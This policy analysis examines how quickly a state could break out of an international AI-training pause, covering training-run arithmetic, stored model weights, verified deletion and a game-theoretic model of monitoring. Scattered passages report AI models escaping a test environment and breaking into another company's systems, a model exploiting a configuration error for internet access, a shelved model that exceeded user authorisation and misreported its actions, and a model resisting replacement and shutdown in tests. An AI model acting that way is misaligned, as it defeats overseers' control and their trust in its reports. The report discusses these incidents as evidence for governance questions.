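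An agreement could instead name a dangerous ability, as OpenAI's internal safety rules already do. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had preliminary evidence on 7 August that its model Astra might meet this standard, and it announced on 1 September that Astra did. If an agreement had forbidden that ability, OpenAI would have had no breakout time left.

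A limit on a named ability is closer to what governments worry about, but the ability is harder to measure. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100 per cent on one hacking test, but the company worried that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Even with unrestricted access to its own model, OpenAI needed 25 days to get from preliminary evidence to a conclusion. Foreign inspectors with less access would probably take longer. A broader limit would be harder still. On 30 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Governments would need to agree on how to measure "smarter" to enforce such limits.

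The third candidate is AI that can automate AI research. The 2025 draft treaty is meant to stop AI development before this point, for fear of a feedback loop in which AI systems could produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rough idea of how far away this is. On 6 September the company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 18 months later. The company's own target may be optimistic, and it assumes no limits on its chips. Forecasters cited in the draft treaty gave median dates between 2028 and 2033 for the automation of AI research, but those forecasts date from 2025.

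A limit on automated research might allow a breakout time of a year and a half or several years, if a developer stopped at the level of September 2026 and later resumed at its old pace. The breakout time would be shorter if the developer stopped later.

### The length of a training run

Of the three candidates, only the first allows a calculation like the one for Iran. The time a run takes is the number of operations divided by the rate at which the chips perform them:

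time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some fail.

Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the size of the run that produced gpt-oss-120B. Suppose that a developer has 100,000 chips, that each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that utilisation is 35 per cent. Together the chips perform 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The run takes about 14.3 million seconds, or 165 days. With a million chips it takes about 17 days. The same assumptions give these times for smaller runs and a smaller site:

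| Size of the run | 5,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (the draft treaty's limit) | 6.6 days | 8 hours | 48 minutes |
| 5 × 10²⁴ (about the size of gpt-oss-120B's run) | 33 days | 40 hours | 4 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (the example) | 9 years | 165 days | 17 days |

The shortest times in the table are theoretical, because a small run cannot use a million chips efficiently. Still, a breakout time for AI means little without both the size of the run and the number of chips. A developer with 100,000 chips could cross the draft treaty's limit in one working day but would need more than five months for the larger run.

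The inputs are open to dispute, as the output of Iran's centrifuges was. A speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second is about the maximum for Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip, and newer chips are faster. The 2025 treaty's drafters assumed 50 per cent utilisation when they estimated training costs. At that rate, the run would take 116 days instead of 165. If the chips were also twice as fast, it would take 58 days.

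The calculation also leaves out work before and after the run. Beforehand, a developer has to choose a design, prepare the data and test ideas on smaller models. The long first stage of training is *pretraining*, in which the model learns general abilities from a large body of data. After that comes *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Some runs also fail. A team that had prepared before the pause could skip most of the early work, so these omissions matter less for a restart than for a new project.

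The biggest uncertainty is how many operations a dangerous model would need. On 100,000 chips, the run would take 17 days if the model needs a tenth of the operations in the example, and four and a half years if it needs ten times as many. By comparison, estimates of an IR-1 centrifuge's output in the Iran debate differed by a factor of two.

### Four routes past the limit

The quickest route is to restart a halted run on chips that the developer has already declared to inspectors, because the chips, power and staff are already in place. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so they can continue from the last copy. If the 165-day run had stopped four-fifths of the way through, the remainder would take 33 days. A developer that had kept finished models would have a further head start. The building would look the same from outside, particularly if it had been serving customers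 during the pause. Outsiders could detect the restart only by learning what the chips were doing, either from monitoring equipment or from someone on the staff.

If the declared chips are under guard, a state could still build new data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, and that the fastest plan for a site drawing a gigawatt of power allows 12 months. Finke uses these figures to justify the four months' notice for leaving an agreement. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips and started to build, the members would need to be free of the limit by the time the data centre was ready.

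If a state already has 100,000 chips, building a site for them would take four months and the run another 165 days, or about nine and a half months in total. Outsiders would have a good chance of noticing, because a large site needs land, equipment and a great deal of electricity. Finke warns that construction times could fall, for instance if data centres just large enough for the limit to apply become easier to build.

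Hidden sites are the AI version of sneakout. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that covert data centres may be hard to find and that inspectors should track the chips instead, because few companies can make them. They also warn about *distributed training*, in which several sites work on the same model over long-distance links. Sites with around 5,000 chips each might together complete a run that none could manage alone. By the calculation above, twenty such sites would need 165 days for the larger run, and probably longer because of delays in the links between them. One site of that size could break the draft treaty's limit in a week.

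The time needed to break out in secret depends mostly on when the state began preparing. A hidden site probably takes longer to build than an open one of the same size, because its builders have to disguise the power supply and deliveries. But the state could have built it before the agreement, or set aside chips it never declared. In that case the breakout time is only the training time. Outsiders might notice chips missing from sellers' records or unusual electricity use, or hear from a defector, but they would have a poor chance of detecting the training run itself.

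The last route is research that gets more out of the permitted compute, which a cap on training compute alone would not stop. A method that halved the operations a model needs would cut the time in the example from 165 days to 83 with the same chips, and a larger improvement could bring the model under the legal limit. This research needs a capable team and some compute for experiments. Nobody has a good estimate of how long it would take to reach a particular capability this way, because discoveries are hard to predict. This route is also the hardest for outsiders to see, and the draft treaty relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research.

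The gap between leading and following developers can be used to check these estimates, because it covers research, data and training together. Finke puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in November that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The 2025 treaty's drafters estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expected the next country to catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere.

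These figures describe how long it takes to reach a level that others have already reached. Followers learn from the leaders' published methods and products, and they know the goal is attainable. A state breaking out beyond the existing frontier would have neither advantage, but if it was a leader before the pause, it would start much nearer to the forbidden level than a follower does.

### How companies stopped and restarted in 2026

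No government has stopped AI training under an international agreement and then resumed it. The closest evidence of how long a restart takes comes from the accounts of two American companies that halted or delayed frontier training in 2026 for their own safety reasons.

OpenAI halted training twice. In July, a group of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down part of its training software, which it later restored with tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned run was still on hold. In September, OpenAI halted training again after another model in training used a configuration error to get limited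 internet access.

| Company | What stopped | When | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL on the latest models intended for release | From late July | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | The largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 18 August | 28 August |
| OpenAI | RL and internal use of its frontier models | From about 20 September | 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Due to start in November | January at the earliest |

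The September halt lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI spent that time having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems and fixing the flaws they found. A government in a hurry could skip that work, so restarting training may take much less than 11 days.

Changes to the computing environment did slow OpenAI down, though. Its RL computing fell sharply after 20 July while teams adapted their work to the new restrictions, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. An agreement that took equipment apart or changed how the data centres work could impose similar delays on a violator. The halts were also short, and staff kept their jobs while the chips stayed powered. After a two-year halt, many of the engineers would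 have moved on, and restarting would probably take longer than it did in October.

Outsiders learned of the restarts from OpenAI. It reported the August restart four days afterwards. It resumed training again on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This 22-day delay was longer than the 17 days in which a million chips could complete the example run. OpenAI had no international duty to tell anyone, so the delay is weak evidence of how well an inspected agreement would work. But it shows how much time a violator could gain if others had to rely on its announcements.

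OpenAI's figures from August also show that chips can move to other models when a limit covers only some. On 7 August the company restricted Astra to more secure systems. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class RL fell by 59.2 per cent, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss. Those percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in these workloads and that total use fell by only around 2 per cent. OpenAI concluded that computing power subject to new controls will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses". During a pause on the largest models, a developer might therefore shift its chips to research on smaller ones, and some of that research could shorten the next large run.

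Since October the two companies have moved in different directions. OpenAI has been training again, although it now trains its frontier models without internet access until it has better safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. On 16 November OpenAI announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would examine its "largest reinforcement learning run to date" (Releasebot, *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). The announcement does not give the run's start date, and the run may be the one that OpenAI restarted in August. Either way, the two halts had not kept OpenAI from its largest reinforcement learning run by mid-November.

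Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until at least January, Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, which is how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. He said no incident had prompted the delay and the company would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory.

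Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the time lost to the delay, though far from all of it, according to UA.News. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models to safety work. If they stay in their new jobs, this could slow a later restart more than idle chips would. But they still know how to train a frontier model, and the company could move them back.

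### Does better AI speed up the next step?

Enriching uranium for a second bomb takes as many separative work units as for the first, because enriched uranium does not improve the centrifuges. But a better AI model might speed up the research that produces the next model, in which case the time needed to get from a limit to a forbidden capability would depend on how good the permitted models are.

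Suppose a developer needs four steps of research to get from the limit to the forbidden capability, and each would take three months without help from AI, for a total of 12 months. If the model from each step cuts the time for the next by a third, the steps take 3, 2, 1.3 and 0.9 months, a total of about seven. Governments that noticed the violation at the end of the second step would have six months left without AI help and a little over two with it.

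OpenAI's measurements provide some evidence that AI is speeding up its research. By mid-August, the company's median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. The research staff got 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. The number of experiments per active researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, and the agents succeeded more often at tasks of several levels of difficulty.

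Most of those figures measure how much researchers use AI, and heavy use doesn't necessarily make discoveries much faster, as OpenAI itself acknowledges. The company's stock of chips also grew over the same period, which could explain part of the increase in experiments. In the last six months of its data, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents produced, and people still chose the research priorities.

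There is also some outside evidence, though it is thin. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that a METR study published in November found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Anthropic had agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, so the finding does not rest only on the company's view of itself. But the study covers one company, and its result depends on how it measured improvement.

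Even if the figure is right, doubling the speed once is different from a feedback loop. If AI help makes research twice as fast and the gain stops there, the 12 months in the example become six, and governments can plan around six. In a loop, each new model raises the speed again. Telling the two apart would take repeated measurements over several generations of models.

The main reason to doubt a fast loop is that some parts of research are harder to automate than others. Suppose AI makes half of a project ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The project then takes 55 per cent of the original time, making it 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and slow future progress. It adds that chip supply may become a tighter constraint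 as other obstacles disappear.

An agreement can do more about the supply of chips than about any other constraint on breakout. Faster research does not by itself shorten a training run. Suppose a violator needs 12 months of research and then the 165-day run, about 17 months in all. Doubling the speed of research cuts the total to a little over 11 months. Research at ten times the speed cuts it to between six and seven months, most of it training. Further gains would have to come from a better algorithm, which would reduce the number of operations, or from more chips.

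That reasoning holds only while training needs a large number of chips. If AI systems found a way to train a dangerous model with a hundredth of the operations, the training run would take under two days on the same 100,000 chips, and a site with 5,000 chips could finish it in about a month.

Anthropic has begun trying to slow the feedback. It will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, UNN reports, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. He does not think current models can build their successors without people, but he thinks they may soon be able to. A company can reverse such a rule as quickly as it adopted it, and a state that had decided to break out would have no reason to wait.

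## What can a state do at once with trained models it has kept?

The 165-day training run in the earlier example delays only a state that still has to train its model. A state that finished training before the agreement and kept the weights only has to copy the weights and load them onto chips to break out.

### Copying a trained model

Training a frontier model is slow and hard to hide. OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra in what was then its largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Copying a trained model is quick and needs very little equipment.

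Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a model that size takes up a terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard drive. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a link that carries 10 billion bits a second can copy the model in a little over 13 minutes.

To run the model, a developer has to fit its weights into the chips' memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640. Two servers have 1,280, which is enough for the weights, with some room for the text the model is working on. Newer chips have more than twice as much memory, so one server may be enough.

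The 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need more than five years to train a model up to the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so the rule is a strong barrier to secret training. But 16 H100s have just enough memory to run an already trained model with a trillion weights.

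A larger model would not fit. OpenAI and Anthropic do not usually publish the size of their models, but a model with ten trillion weights would need at least 125 H100s just to hold it in memory. Copying it would still take only a little over two hours.

Copying also speeds up, because each new copy can itself be copied. If the number of copies of the trillion-weight model doubles every 13 minutes, a state could go from one to more than 8,000 in about three hours. That many copies would be more than enough for a site with 100,000 chips.

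### What works on the first day

A state that has kept a model's weights can use everything the model could do when training stopped, including abilities never released to the public. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI first offered Astra only to businesses, so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems, and compared this with Anthropic's restricted release of its model Mythos. OpenAI limited Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Restrictions like these apply to customers, and a state that held the weights could ignore them. A small amount of further training could usually also undo any training to refuse requests.

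If an agreement forbids an ability that a stored model already has, such as Astra's "Critical" hacking ability, the breakout time may be less than a day.

Using a model on a large scale takes longer because it depends on how many chips the state has. Suppose that 16 chips can run 100 copies of a model at once, and that a research programme needs 50,000 copies working for a month. A state with 8,000 chips could finish in a month, while one with 16 would need almost 42 years. The figure of 100 is an assumption, and the true number varies a lot with the model and the task, but doubling the chips would still halve the time.

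The danger of a stored model on the first day therefore depends on what the agreement was meant to prevent. A few copies might be enough to find a serious flaw in another country's power grid or to help someone design a pathogen. Changing the military balance, or replacing much of a country's research staff, would probably take many thousands of copies working for months, and the state would then have to turn the results into equipment or better models. Other governments would have some of that time to respond.

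Further training also takes time, but a state that has kept a *base model*, the product of pretraining, can skip the longest stage of training. In the earlier example, that saves up to 165 days on 100,000 chips. *GPT 6*, a commentator's web page, estimates that OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra from about January to July 2026 and released it on 3 September. Those dates are not OpenAI's own, but if they are roughly right, pretraining took about six of the eight months. A developer that had kept only the base model would have needed to repeat the last two months.

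A state could also use a model it didn't train, by stealing the file or taking it from a company on its own territory. The breakout time then depends on how well the least careful holder protects its copy.

### What companies keep

AI companies normally keep their old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases or uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It said this would avoid "irreversibly closing any doors" and let it make past models available again.

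Anthropic's reasons for keeping its old models had nothing to do with breakout. Researchers can learn from them, and some users miss them. The company also thinks that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, though it calls this the most speculative of its reasons. Another reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and it took harmful actions to avoid being shut down when the testers left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will behave better if replacement does not mean deletion.

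When a company retires a model, it usually only stops running it. Storing models is cheaper than offering them to the public, and the cost of offering them rises roughly in line with their number, so Anthropic stops running most of its old ones. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The news site The Decoder reported that Anthropic still kept it available because it was popular, but made no such promise for later models.

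A developer can also shelve a model without deleting it. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. But OpenAI may use the model's base for further training that leads to later models, according to *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo.

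OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it shelved the previous version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that training had only recently resumed, but not whether the two versions share a base. A new 165-day run could not have fitted into those 50 days, so unless OpenAI used far more chips than in the example, it must have started from weights it already had or from a run already under way.

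OpenAI has "deactivated" the unreleased model that played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). It is unclear whether the weights still exist, because a company can deactivate a model just by no longer running it.

A government might have little use for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, since a tool that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is dangerous to its owner too. Other models are withheld from the public because they work too well, as with the full version of Astra. If releasing a model were banned, the company would still have the files for both kinds.

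### Can anyone verify that a model is gone?

An inspector can get strong evidence that a particular device no longer holds a model, for example through a *proof of erasure*. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill all its storage, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of that data. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that kept anything else would be missing some of the random data.

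Suppose the owner of a 10-terabyte drive tries to keep a one-terabyte model on it. At least a tenth of the random data would be missing. If the inspector asks for 100 randomly chosen pieces, the chance that the drive has all of them is 0.9^100, or about 0.003 per cent. If the owner had compressed the model to half its size, the chance of escaping detection would still be only about 0.6 per cent.

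The inspector has to know how much the drive can really hold and cut it off from other computers that could store the missing data and supply the answers. Inspectors who don't trust the owner on either point could shred the drive instead.

None of this can show that no other copy exists. Copying a file doesn't change the original, so inspectors can't tell from a drive whether it has been copied. They would have to rely on other evidence, such as network records (which the owner may have altered) and interviews with staff. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking many kinds of claim about AI. These methods would probably work better against a company with hundreds of engineers than against a small group in an intelligence service.

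The problem grows with the number of places where a copy might be. A company might have kept a model on working servers, in backups and at a cloud provider. If there are 40 such places and inspectors have a 1 per cent chance of missing a copy at each, the chance that at least one copy survives is about 33 per cent.

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage here, because uranium and plutonium can be weighed and diverting some shrinks the stock. Inspectors add what a plant had at the start of a period to what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they find. If a plant started with 100 kilograms of plutonium, received 50 and shipped 30, it should have 120. If inspectors find 112, 8 kilograms are missing, which is the IAEA's figure for one bomb.

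Nuclear accounting has its own weaknesses. Measurement errors grow with the amount of material, so if a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, inspectors cannot rule out a loss of 80 kilograms from the figures alone. Inspectors may also know how much material there is but not where it is, as with Iran's uranium since the strikes of 2025. But the amount in the IAEA's last count still limits how many bombs Iran could make from that stock. A stored model has no comparable limit, because one missed copy can become thousands within hours.

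Verification would be easier for a model that inspectors had watched since its training. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring it closely, so that outsiders can account for every running copy. They also propose limiting how much data can flow in and out of groups of chips, which has a different purpose but would also slow copying. At a million bits a second, a one-terabyte file would take about three months to transfer, though the same connection could carry text to several hundred users. Inspectors would still have to stop anyone carrying a drive out of the building.

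If a model's weights had never left such a site, erasing every drive there would be good evidence that the model was gone. But if a company trained the model before inspectors arrived, they cannot reconstruct where its weights have been.

Once a state has declared that it deleted every copy of a model, any surviving copy would prove a violation, as would any sign that someone is running the model. This holds even if no one could verify the deletion when it was declared. If the state may lawfully store the model, finding a copy is not evidence of a violation. Anyone who keeps a secret copy also has to trust everyone who knows about it not to reveal it.

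### How much are stored weights worth?

Stored weights can't be used without chips, which inspectors can count. This is the most common reply to worries about stored weights, and it is a good one for large-scale use. It is weaker for uses that need only a few copies of a model, because 16 chips are easy to hide.

Inspectors can count chips without knowing what the chips are doing. The 2025 draft treaty would let existing models stay in use, and its monitoring begins by distinguishing training new models from running existing ones. A state that secretly ran a forbidden stored model on declared chips would pass that test because the model already exists, so inspectors would also have to know which model was running.

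Scher and Thiergart describe hardware that could help with this by running only code that both sides had approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. It could also check that the weights in use were the ones evaluators had tested. But they warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-resourced state.

A stored model soon becomes obsolete while development continues. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, had a successor within two months. But the frontier does not advance during a pause, so a model that was ahead of the permitted level when the pause began would still be ahead years later. It might even become more useful if researchers found better ways to train it further.

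Hacking ability is a partial exception. The businesses that got early access to Astra could use it to find and fix their own security weaknesses. If enough of them do, the same model will find less to exploit in a few years, even if nobody builds a better one. The model's owner would lose much of its hacking advantage during a long pause, provided defenders were allowed to use a comparable model.

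Deletion can achieve only so much, because destroying private models would still leave everyone with the best open one. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, many of which are published. This suggests that destroying the leading American models would set back the starting point for a breakout by perhaps seven months of ordinary progress, or less if open models caught up before the agreement took effect.

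### Destroying the strongest models first

The argument for destroying the strongest models before a pause is that it gives other states more time to respond. If a state can reach the forbidden capability by loading a file, no realistic response will come in time. Without the file, the state has to train the model again, which takes longer and gives outsiders more to see. The extra time depends on the chips available to the state. The times below are for repeating the earlier example of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and they assume that the state still has its code, data and staff.

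| Chips available | Breakout time if the state kept the weights | Breakout time if the weights are gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | Hours | 17 days |
| 100,000 | Hours | 165 days |
| 50,000 | Hours | 11 months |
| 10,000 | Hours | 4½ years |

In the hypothetical case at the start of the report, other governments needed nine months to detect a violation, decide and act. Destroying the weights makes the margin positive if the state keeps 50,000 chips, but not if it keeps 100,000. Reducing the number of chips but leaving the weights would achieve nothing against a state that only wanted to run the model it had. An agreement that relied on breakout time would therefore need to deal with both the chips and the weights.

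These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of deleting a model. A state could start from the best open model instead of from nothing, or use a method discovered since the original training run. It might also have kept the weights it claimed to delete.

Destroying models would also hurt some parties more than others. If everyone had to return to the level of the best open model, the country with the strongest private models would lose its whole lead, while a country whose companies publish their best work would lose almost nothing. The United States is therefore unlikely to volunteer. Users would lose tools they rely on, and defenders would lose models they use to find flaws in their own systems. Anthropic would have to break its promise to preserve its models, and anyone who shares its concern about how models behave when they face deletion would see a further risk.

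A more serious objection is that destroying trained models makes a hidden copy more valuable. An eleventh copy changes little when ten companies hold similar models, but a state that secretly kept its copy after everyone else destroyed theirs would have the only one. Charles Glaser makes a similar objection to nuclear disarmament, that a rival's first few warheads could be the only ones in existence. The danger of such a monopoly would depend on how quickly the others could train a replacement, and therefore on how many chips the agreement had left them.

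### Holding the keys jointly

Two governments could instead encrypt the weights and divide the key between them, so that neither could open the file alone. Suppose, for simplicity, that the key is 58. One government receives a random number, 91, and the other receives 67. The two numbers add up to 158, and the last two digits are the key. Neither government can learn anything about the key from its own number, because that number is compatible with every key from 00 to 99. A real key would have about 78 digits, far too many to guess.

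The seals that inspectors put on North Korea's equipment in 1994 could show that someone had broken in but could not stop them from using what was inside. Splitting the key to stored models between two governments could stop either from using them alone. Unlike deletion, joint custody is reversible, so a company could keep its models for research, and both governments could unlock them together if a third country broke out. That would reduce the danger that a cheat ends up with the only copy.

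People have suggested outside custody for other reasons. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, relayed the criticism that Anthropic's promise to preserve its model weights lasts only as long as the company does. He proposed a commitment that others would take over the weights if the company ceased to exist and hold them until they were safe to release.

Splitting a key between two governments gives each a veto, so an unrelated dispute could lock both out of models that their hospitals or power companies used. They could give a third share to an international body and let any two of the three shares unlock the file. Neither government could then block access alone, but each would have to trust the body not to side with its rival.

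The protection ends when someone runs the model, because the chips need the weights in readable form. The owner of the data centre could try to copy them then. Preventing this would require the kind of secure hardware that Scher and Thiergart describe, or guards from both sides.

Joint custody also fails if the owner made a copy before encrypting the file. For new models, the parties could avoid this by encrypting the weights from the start of training, at a site both sides watched. Astra and Mythos are already trained, so each government would have to take the other's word that no other copy existed.

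## Does a safe margin stay safe?

Suppose two governments have dealt with stored models as well as they can, begin a pause with a comfortable margin, and both comply. The margin can still shrink, because a pause on training does not stop them from buying chips. A state that breaks out after two years may have far more chips than it had on the first day. Iran's breakout time was due to fall from a year only because the limits on its centrifuges would expire, whereas breakout time in an AI pause could fall while every limit stayed in force.

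In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan examines how long a pause can last before one side would do better to cheat.

### A fixed gap that takes less time to close

Gan's model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower improves through its own research, which depends on how many chips it has and how good its current models are. It also learns from the leader, a process Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. At first it supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

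If the leader halted and the follower did not, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, although it is only six months behind. It would close most of the gap quickly by copying, but would have to cover the rest mainly through its own, much weaker research. Gan calls those 12 months the *catch-up time*, which is the equivalent of breakout time in Iran's case. The *response window* is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Inspectors have to discover a secret advance within that window.

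While both countries comply, neither improves its AI models, so the gap between them stays the same. But chips keep accumulating, and their stock is assumed to double every six months. Four times the computing power is assumed to only double the pace of research, so each country's capacity for research doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after two years has 16 times as many chips as at the start, and its own research runs four times as fast. Diffusion is no faster than before, but the follower depends most on its own research when it has nearly caught up, so its catch-up time still falls by more than half, to 5.74 months.

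An inspection standard that is adequate at the start of a pause can therefore become useless later. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret programme would find it in time at the start. After 12 months of compliance, the catch-up time is down to 8.61 months, so they would find it only after the follower had overtaken the leader. Nothing that outsiders normally compare, such as the quality of each side's best model, would have changed.

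### How much monitoring, and at what price

To find out when an agreement stops being worth keeping, Gan gives each outcome a value. Each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint and 1.0 from an open race. If one country breaks out while its rival keeps waiting, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. Monitoring discovers secret advances at random, at some average rate per month, and lowers both countries' values in proportion to that rate. If it discovers an advance within the response window, the rival restarts and both countries are back in a race.

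To deter a breakout, inspectors need a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time (0.7 divided by 2.2), by the earlier condition for when complying is the better choice. With a 12-month window, that requires an average of 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months. Halving the window doubles the frequency needed.

Both countries also have to accept the cost of monitoring. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept monitoring that costs more than 1.5. At the cost Gan assumes, that limits monitoring to at most 0.056 findings a month.

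| Months into the pause | Chips compared with the start | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 2× | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 4× | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 8× | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 16× | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The two requirements meet when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. In a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth. The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would do better in a race, which is worth 1.0, than in a properly monitored pause.

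Gan's test case is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. That five-year pause is more than three times as long as the main example can support.

In this model, monitoring can deter a breakout that would probably succeed if tried. If inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time, it still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Monitoring makes a breakout unattractive but does little to stop a government that tries one anyway. Cutting the chance of success on the first day to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month, which costs about 5.2 at Gan's prices. That is more than three times the 1.5 that either country would pay. Even if both spent that much, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time.

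### What moves the date

Gan varies the inputs one at a time, and the date moves a long way.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month instead of none | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
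| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as many chips as the leader | Never starts |

With monitoring at half the cost, a follower that broke out after month 31.8 could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended, so the agreement does not really fail at that point.

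Restart times deserve more attention than the paper gives them. Gan's main example assumes that the leader restarts the moment inspectors report a violation. A company might resume training within days, but governments also have to decide, and the earlier hypothetical case allowed seven months for deciding and acting. By Gan's figures, a delay of more than about five months would prevent the agreement from starting. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could start despite a seven-month delay, but it would hold for only about five months.

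An agreement is much harder to start between rivals who are more alike. A follower that has as many chips as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, because it relies on its own research and hardly needs to copy. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either side would pay for. Halving the price of monitoring would reduce the critical window to 3.45 months and let the agreement start.

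If the two countries are equal in capability as well, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately, so there is no gap to close and no window in the original sense. Gan then asks how many months of full-speed progress the cheat would need to be ahead before its rival could no longer recover. If a six-month lead is enough, no agreement is possible. If the cheat needs nine months, the agreement can hold until month 5.7, and if it needs twelve, until month 12.4. This result should worry anyone planning a pause between the United States and China, because an agreement is politically easiest to justify when neither side expects to win.

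### How much depends on chosen numbers

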